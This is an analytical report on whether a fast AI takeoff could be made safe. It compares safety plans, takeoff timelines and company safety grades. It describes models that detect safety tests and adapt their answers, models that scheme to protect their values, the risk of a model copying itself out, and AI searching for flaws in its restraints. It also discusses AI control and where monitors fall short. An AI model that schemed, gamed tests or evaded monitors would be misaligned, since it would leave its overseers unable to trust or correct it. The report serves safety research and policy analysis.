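Chan and colleagues reach a similar view but sound more alarmed. The 22 authors include Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They agree that the gains haven't reached the threshold yet, but think the newest systems are probably approaching it. They say governments should take seriously the possibility that AI will do all AI research within a few years. Some of them work for companies that benefit when people think their products are powerful, but the group also wants governments to inspect and restrain those companies, so self-interest is a less convincing explanation for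 their alarm.

Epoch's index partly supports the sceptics. Its highest score has risen by around 15 points a year since late 2024, with no clear acceleration, although the companies used far more AI in their research towards the end of that period. This is good evidence that no explosion had begun by September, but weaker evidence about 2027, because most of the increase in AI use came after April and new methods take time to reach finished models. Progress would also be steady if AI's help were only just making up for the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

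### Would faster AI research lead to superintelligence?

An explosion in AI research might not produce a system that is better than people at nearly everything. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities that help with AI research from broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. A computer can check within minutes whether a change to some code makes it run faster, so AI systems can practise such tasks millions of times. It can't check a business plan or a new drug that way. AI could therefore improve quickly in mathematics and programming but slowly elsewhere.

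In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) doubts that general superintelligence would follow soon after the automation of AI research. On this view, a system learns to solve problems well only by encountering them, and many can't be encountered inside a data centre. A company would first have to use its systems in hospitals, factories and offices, which would take time and give everyone else a chance to see what was coming.

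This would make a takeoff slower, but it might not keep people safe. Carlsmith argues that to be dangerous, AI systems need only outdo people at tasks that bring power. One such task is hacking, which a system can practise inside a data centre. A narrow intelligence explosion could also produce a better way of learning that needs much less experience of the outside world.

### Comparing AI progress with a grant round

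The Alignment Project shows how quickly a government can start to fund research. AISI opened it to applications on 30 July 2025, and the UK government announced the awards 205 days later, on 20 February 2026.

AISI had planned to be quicker. According to its *How to apply*, applicants had six weeks to submit a short proposal. AISI would choose the best within a week, spend four weeks helping those applicants improve their plans, and decide between 5 and 19 November. The announcement came 93 to 107 days later, though some applicants may have heard privately before then. The delay may have been related to the more than 800 applications or to the new funders who joined. Even after a decision, recipients had to sign an agreement and begin work before they got any money, because AISI normally pays monthly in arrears.

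METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time, where length is how long a task takes a skilled person. In January 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. Later estimates by AISI and in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put the doubling time at about four months. Over 205 days, task length would have grown about fivefold if it doubled every 89 days and about threefold if it doubled every four months. METR put GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6, released six months later, at about 12 hours. That is a doubling about every three and a half months, which falls between those two rates.

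If the length keeps doubling every four months, it will reach about 1,500 hours by June 2028, or around nine months of full-time work. Chan and colleagues mention a similar extrapolation. But METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure lengths above 16 hours, so it is hard to check whether the trend has continued.

The comparison shows that a researcher who designed a project for the models of July 2025 would begin work on noticeably more capable ones. This hardly matters for a theorem about debate, but it matters a lot for an experiment on how a particular model behaves. The comparison doesn't show that safety research fell three or five times further behind, because METR's tasks are mainly in software, and a model that can work for longer isn't necessarily more dangerous by the same factor. Other safety researchers also kept working while AISI was choosing projects, and better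 models helped some of them work faster.

In a takeoff, the same delay would matter much more. At the tenfold pace that Chan and colleagues describe, 205 days would bring more than five years of progress at today's rate. In the illustration where *r* is 2, a grant round that opened just after the second doubling would announce its awards 12 doublings later. A real takeoff would probably reach some limit before then, but a government still couldn't wait for one to begin before inviting applications.

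### What has to be ready beforehand

Some safety research, such as training out a fault that already has a good test, can wait, because AI agents would do it better and faster during a takeoff than people can now. Other research has to be done before a takeoff, either because it would take years however clever the researchers were, or because people need the results before they can trust AI to do the rest.

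For example, before people hand alignment research over to a model, they need a reliable way to detect whether it is secretly working against them, and they can't safely ask the model to invent one.

Tools for inspecting data centres also have to be ready before a takeoff, because engineers need years to build, test and install them. Governments that wanted to pace AI development during a takeoff could use only the tools already in place. Defences against engineered diseases also take time to deploy. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient.

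Governments also need to know whether a takeoff has begun. AI companies hold most of the relevant information, such as how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments and AI systems that do research. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider paying outside groups to measure progress and requiring companies to report such spending figures. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The answers would help show whether a shortage of chips would slow an intelligence explosion. The survey would be cheap and would probably take less time than a grant round.

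Some questions can't be answered in advance because they concern systems that don't exist yet. For example, nobody can test in 2026 whether a particular model from 2028 hides its aims. But people can decide now what evidence they would require before letting such a model build its successor, and who would have the power to stop the work until they had that evidence.

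## Does any programme have a credible plan for a fast takeoff?

No programme has published a plan that would probably work if a takeoff lasted a month. The candidate plans for a takeoff of a year are better, but they depend on unfinished research or unsigned agreements.

### What a credible plan would need

A plan can be credible without being certain to work. At a minimum, it should meet five conditions:

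1. It names the steps, who takes them and roughly how long each one takes.
2. Its method works on AI systems that are smarter than the people using it.
3. It includes a test that could fail while there is still time to change course.
4. Somebody has the authority to stop if the test fails.
5. It explains what happens if rivals don't cooperate.

The hardest condition for a plan to meet is probably that it works on smarter systems, because researchers have no such systems to practise on. In *High-level hopes for AI alignment* (Cold Takes), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, compares studying deception in AI that is too weak to deceive anyone to studying human medicine only on mice. He compares preparing for AI far beyond human ability to planning for first contact with extraterrestrials.

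A test is useful only if a dangerous system would fail it. OpenAI says its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to a headline on AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety*, a news aggregator. If so, a pass is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be. Whoever reads the result must also be willing to act on it, which is harder if stopping would let a competitor take the lead.

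### The short-timeline question

In *What's the short timeline plan?* (January 2025), Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, complained that nobody had a detailed public plan. He imagined an AI company that expects to build AGI by 2027 and will follow any plan he gives it, as long as the plan delays it by no more than three months. He wanted to have a good plan ready but thought he didn't.

A short timeline, in which powerful AI arrives soon, isn't the same as a fast takeoff afterwards. Hobbhahn expected AI to match a top researcher at an AI company in 2027 and billions of superhuman systems to be working by 2030. That takeoff would last about three years, so a plan that fails on his schedule would also fail on a shorter one.

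He sets two minimum goals. The first is security good enough that nobody can steal the model and the model can't copy itself out. The second is that the first AI to greatly speed up alignment research must not be scheming, or secretly working towards its own aims. If it is, people must be able to catch it or stop it from succeeding. The company would then use this AI to do perhaps 100 years of safety research in less than a year. At that rate, the people in charge would have to absorb about two years of research every week.

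To reach those goals, Hobbhahn assumes no scientific breakthroughs and relies on improved versions of existing tools. Developers would keep models reasoning in words that people can read, even if this doubled the cost of ordinary uses and made high-stakes ones five times as expensive. Other programs would monitor the models' reasoning and actions. If the reasoning became unreadable, the main defence would be AI control, which limits what the model can do on the assumption that it is scheming. He compares these measures to fitting a car with brakes before anyone has thought about seat belts or airbags.

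He also points out a contradiction in his own plan. A company that won't wait more than three months might not make sacrifices for readable reasoning either. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra, despite its less readable reasoning, supports his worry.

### The answers it drew

Several replies dispute his assumption that governments will not act in time. One describes a government-led plan in which researchers would show senior officials what dangerous models can do, prepare emergency procedures, and develop ways to verify an international agreement before anyone wanted to sign one. They would also decide in advance what the other companies should do if one company got too far ahead to catch. Another reply suggests that public alarm could make a treaty between the US and China possible within a year, or even weeks.

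Another respondent asked what a careful company would do about everyone else. DeepSeek released a model roughly as good as OpenAI's o1 about nine weeks after o1 came out, probably without stealing anything. If that gap is typical, a company that aligns its own system has about nine weeks before somebody else can build an equally capable unaligned one. Hobbhahn leaves this largely unanswered. He assumes that only one or a few projects, almost certainly American, will lead.

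Another reply is that companies should not build AI vastly beyond human ability. They would instead use systems near human level to speed up work on governance, and governments would enforce the limit. This avoids the need for a safety method that works on a superintelligence, but everyone who could build one would have to obey the limit.

One critic was less pessimistic, arguing that readable reasoning and good monitoring would very likely be enough to show that the first AI able to do useful research wasn't scheming. Hobbhahn partly agreed. He had written as if leaving out any of his main measures would probably lead to catastrophe, but said he meant that the risk would be higher than humanity should accept.

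Hobbhahn found earlier lists of what a company should do insufficient for what was at stake, including *The Checklist* (2024) by Sam Bowman, who leads a safety team at Anthropic. One response to *The Checklist* calls for more than three years between the arrival of AI systems that can replace human safety researchers and the point when competition forces a company to build much more capable ones. A fast takeoff would allow at most a third of that time.

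Josh Clymer of Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI control, answered later that month with *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (Clymer, 2025), a plan for an imaginary responsible developer called Magma. The paper calls it "a dangerous plan for a dangerous world." Magma at first improves its models as aggressively as it can. It spends most of its safety budget preparing for later dangers, especially on security and on learning to get safety research out of AI systems. It aims for one of three outcomes: AI takes over the research from people, the industry agrees to pause, or Magma voluntarily destroys itself.

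Clymer acknowledges that a company must keep up with its competitors to have influence, since one that falls behind can't do much with its safety methods. But every leading company can see itself as Magma, and if three of them follow the plan's first step, they will end up in a race.

### How much time each plan needs

Ryan Greenblatt, also of Redwood Research, sorts plans by how much time people are willing to buy. Greenblatt (2025) labels them A to E.

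| Plan | Who acts | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Countries cooperating closely | About 10 years |
| B | The US government, protecting a national lead | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading company, using up its lead | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company that mostly doesn't care | Whatever it can get, with little computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost none |

He puts the chance of an AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E. These are personal guesses, but they show that he expects little from technical work alone. People still do technical work under Plan D, but he would much rather have the ten years.

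The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has since worked out a scenario of that kind in detail in *AI 2040*, where the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* reported in July 2026 that the group thinks people can slow the development of superintelligence but can't prevent it. Kokotajlo calls a verified slowdown with very open research the least bad plan he knows of, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He thinks the economy could still double every year during the slowdown.

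Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms-control deal. Each country could take the time it needed because it could see that the other wasn't cutting corners. This would address the problem of rivals, but only if both governments acted before the takeoff started. In a June paper for the Hoover Institution, the historian Ferguson (2026) saw little sign of such an agreement. Semafor reports that people who want AI to advance faster have already dismissed the proposal because they don't believe superintelligence would destroy humanity.

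Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, supports the project because he thinks the alternatives are so weak. The blog's *Introducing Plan A* argues that reacting to problems as they arise won't be enough, partly because they may arise too quickly, and that people would also need to know what outcome they were aiming for.

### How reviewers grade the companies

The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, is the most systematic check on the companies' plans. Seven reviewers, including Stuart Russell, graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June. In the "existential safety" domain, Anthropic and OpenAI got D+, Google DeepMind got D, and Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral got F. These grades come from the index's table. According to its text, no company exceeds C−, which suggests a higher top grade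 than the D+ in the table.

For the three leaders, this was by far the weakest of the six domains. Anthropic, for example, got at least a C+ in all the others. The grade covers four indicators:

- whether the company has published a concrete strategy for keeping control of AGI or superintelligence, including when it would stop
- whether it monitors and restrains its own models when staff use them internally
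- how much relevant safety research it publishes
- how much it helps outside researchers, for instance with money or access to models

Only the first of these requires a plan, and the index found no explicit strategy at any of the three leading companies. They did better than the rest because of their research and their support for outsiders, so a D+ roughly means good research without a plan. None of the nine companies had published a numerical limit on the chance that control or alignment would fail.

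In December 2025, Russell asked the companies to prove that the annual risk of losing control was at most one in a hundred million, which he compared to the standard for nuclear reactors (quoted in Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*). That is 100,000 times lower than the risk in Jones's baseline case, about one in a thousand per year. Nobody knows how to prove this about a superintelligence, so a company that took Russell's standard seriously would have to stop trying to build one.

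The index also covered who could stop a dangerous project. OpenAI's leaders can overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group, but a board committee can reverse their decision. At Google DeepMind, it was unclear which body could halt a release without senior executives' agreement. Several companies had also weakened their promises to pause.

### What the grades leave out

The Future of Life Institute depends mostly on what companies choose to publish and can't check whether it is true. Four of the nine companies didn't answer its survey. Z.ai did, and claims to have an internal strategy for existential risk that it hasn't made public, so an F may sometimes mean that a company has kept its plan secret. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give the four indicators, and not every reviewer graded every domain. Their individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much they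 disagreed.

The evidence also predates the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's guidelines on safety cases and OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. The guidelines and the decision might have raised OpenAI's grade, though the attack might have lowered it again.

The institute that publishes the index isn't neutral, as it campaigns for stricter AI laws and organised an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. Companies get credit for endorsing that statement under one of the index's 37 indicators, but that indicator is in a different domain and doesn't affect the existential-safety grades. The institute also chose the reviewers, some of whom have warned about the risk for years. Mistral, which came last overall, objected that the method doesn't suit a company whose models anyone can download,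 according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

These are good reasons not to make much of the difference between a D and a D+. They cast less doubt on the finding that no company has published a full strategy, because a company could disprove it by publishing one.

### Five strategies compared

The table assesses the companies' approach and four other strategies in this field against the five conditions, as of December 2026.

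| Strategy | Named steps | Works on systems smarter than its users | Test that could fail in time | Authority to stop | Answer to rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI aligning its successors | In outline | Unproven | Yes, but a model that hid its aims might pass | Company managers and boards | Stay ahead of them |
| Mathematical guarantees | For software, but not for a superintelligence | Yes, if the specification is complete | Yes, since a proof may not exist | Nobody yet | Make verification cheap enough for everyone |
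| Goal-free AI | Yes | In theory | Proposed, but not yet tried on the real design | The predictor could block an action, but not a company | None yet |
| International halt | In detail | Not needed while the halt lasts | Yes, inspections | Member governments | Sanctions, then disruption |
| Deterrence | In outline | Not needed while the threat works | No agreed sign of a dangerous project | Rival governments, by force | The threat of sabotage |

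The halt is the most credible plan in theory because it doesn't require anyone to control a superintelligence. But it works by preventing a takeoff, so it loses most of its value if governments wait for one to begin. Deterrence has the same weakness, and it also leaves the decision to stop with whichever government is most frightened.

Suppose a takeoff begins with today's preparations and takes ten generations of AI models. People would have about five weeks for each generation if the takeoff lasted a year, but only three days if it lasted a month. In Anthropic's experiment with an early version of Opus 4.8, an automated researcher took about 60 hours to do a small part of the alignment work. In a one-month takeoff, that would leave 12 hours for people to check the result, decide whether to trust it and start the next model.

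| Strategy | Where it fails first in one month | Where it fails first in one year |
|---|---|---|
| AI aligning its successors | People can't check each model before it builds the next | People misjudge the evidence, because the tests share a blind spot |
| Mathematical guarantees | Engineers can't build and install the verified systems | AI finds the proofs, but nobody can specify every kind of harm |
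| Goal-free AI | No full-scale predictor exists, and there is no time to train one | Rivals run their agents without it |
| International halt | Governments can't agree on terms | Inspectors can't find every copy of the systems that already exist |
| Deterrence | Rivals don't notice until it is too late | A government misreads an ordinary project, or attacks and starts a war |

Some of these judgements could be too pessimistic. A government that already had inspectors in the largest data centres could order a pause within days. A company might choose to spend three months on a generation of models that its AI could finish in three days. Neither step needs a scientific breakthrough, but someone has to arrange the inspections, and the company has to be confident that its rivals will wait too.

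In a takeoff that lasts a year, using AI to align its successors seems to have the best chance of the purely technical strategies, because it can start with the systems companies already have. Its chances would be better if the leading developers had agreed beforehand to slow down when their tests failed. In a takeoff that lasts a month, none of the five seems workable unless most of it is already in place.

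### The case that no technical plan will work

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that no technical plan will be ready in time, however much money it gets.

Yudkowsky and Soares start from how companies make AI. Engineers design the training process but not the goals it produces, and they can't read those goals in the finished model. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for eating energy-rich food, and their descendants invented sweeteners with no energy in them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce similar surprises, which might not appear until a system has options it never had in training.

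Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that researchers can experiment only on systems too weak to kill everyone, but their methods have to work on the first system that is strong enough. They compare this to a space probe. Engineers can test it for years on the ground, but conditions in space are different, and they can't reach it for repairs after launch. They think a superintelligence would be worse because it would also look for flaws in its restraints.

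They don't think AI can make the plan work, because an AI clever enough to solve alignment would already be dangerous and a weaker one couldn't solve it. They conclude that the only remaining option is a worldwide halt to AI development.

Critics doubt that the first attempt would be so different from everything before it. In his review of the book, the philosopher William MacAskill objected that evolution is a poor guide, because developers can study a model's behaviour and correct its training as they go. Clara Collier, editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, thought in her review that the argument depended on a sudden jump in ability that the book doesn't properly defend. If many intermediate systems come first, each slightly more capable than the last, researchers would learn from each one.

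This disagreement is as much about the size of each advance in AI as about how quickly the advances come. A probe that travelled one kilometre further on each flight would give its engineers plenty of warning. But small advances help only if people have time to examine the results, so a fast takeoff strengthens Yudkowsky and Soares's argument even if progress is smooth. Their weakest claim is that no AI could be both useful for alignment and safe to use. Existing agents do some alignment research, and people can check the parts of that work that have a clear score.

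### The case that the problem is becoming easier

More optimistic researchers would be content to align a system about as capable as a good human researcher and then have it help align the next one.

Some evidence suggests that this first step is within reach. Even Hobbhahn, who is not an optimist, says that training on human and AI feedback has worked better than he expected in about 2020. Models understand what people want, and training them to be helpful, harmless and honest affects how they behave in situations the training didn't cover. Automated researchers have since made progress on all ten known faults that Anthropic gave them. Developers may also be making the task unnecessarily hard by giving models values of their own, according to one reply to Hobbhahn. A model trained mainly to follow instructions might accept correction more readily, and that might be enough to get to AI that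 can improve alignment methods itself.

However, successful training can make models harder to correct. In the experiments that Hobbhahn describes, some models had absorbed their values so thoroughly that they schemed to protect them. Improvements also do not always carry over from one release to the next, as GPT-6.1 Astra showed.

The optimists' evidence is good, but it comes from systems that people can still mostly understand. It gives some reason for hope about the early part of a one-year takeoff, but much less reason to expect the same methods to keep working through ten generations of systems in a month.

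### The case against planning for a fast takeoff

Some sceptics would spend little effort preparing for a fast takeoff because they think one is very unlikely. Their reasons include the shortage of chips and Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that AI will change the world slowly.

Preparing for an emergency also does harm if the emergency never comes. In Hobbhahn's default scenario, the most advanced models are closed to the public, and the US military helps to protect them. He suggests that a company without a strong safety culture might have to restrict most of its staff, and perhaps dismiss the least trustworthy. If AI develops slowly, measures like these would exclude outside researchers who could have found faults in the models, and give a few people a great deal of power for no good reason.

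Hobbhahn replies that even a 10 percent chance of his timeline requires a plan. That seems right, because writing a plan costs very little. It doesn't follow that most research money should go to the fastest scenarios.

Research funding can reduce more risk when it is spent on a slower takeoff, even if a fast one is more dangerous, as an invented example shows. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance of a fast takeoff, and that a fast takeoff would end in catastrophe 60 percent of the time and a slower one 5 percent of the time. The fast takeoff then contributes 3 percentage points of risk and the slower one 4.75. Suppose also that a budget could remove either a twentieth of the risk from a fast takeoff or a fifth of the risk from a slower one, because a slower takeoff gives people more time to use the results. Spending the budget on the fast case would remove 0.15 points of risk, compared with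 0.95 for the slower case. If the other figures stay the same, the slower case is the better use of the money until the chance of a fast takeoff reaches 25 percent.

Some work, such as better tests for hidden aims, would help in both a fast and a slow takeoff, so funders needn't always choose between them. But sceptics may sensibly neglect research that would help only in a one-month takeoff, even if they aren't sure that such a takeoff is impossible.

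### Many safeguards instead of one plan

Others think it is a mistake to ask for a single plan, because nobody can predict which method will work. In their view, companies should use many imperfect methods and learn from their failures. AI Lab Watch's *What AI companies should do* recommends "if-then" planning, in which a company decides in advance what it will do if a model gains a certain ability or shows a certain warning sign.

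Bowman developed a version of this at Anthropic in 2025, which he called "putting up bumpers". Researchers train a model and test it in many ways for signs of misalignment. If they find any, they rewind the training to before the problem appeared and try again. When a model seems well aligned, they release it gradually and keep monitoring it. If they keep failing in the same way, they change plans or try to explain why alignment doesn't seem possible.

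This suits a field with few theories and many partly useful tools. It can also start at once, which is a large advantage if there is little time. But trying again until a model passes can be misleading. In another invented example, the tests pass every aligned model and catch 90 percent of misaligned ones. If half of all training attempts produce an aligned model, about 9 percent of the models that pass will be misaligned. If only one attempt in 20 does, the figure is about 66 percent. The tests are equally good in both cases, so a company has to look at how often its models fail as well as whether the latest one passed.

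Hobbhahn also favours layers of defence, but he wants experiments to test whether the layers fail together. For instance, researchers could check whether a program that examines a model's internal activity misses the same deceptions as one that reads the model's output. If it does, using both programs is little better than using one. Researchers could run such experiments quickly with today's models.

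A company could also make its safeguards more like a plan by stating how many failed attempts would make it give up on a model. The published steps don't include a number. A company with a rival a few weeks behind would be strongly tempted to try once more.
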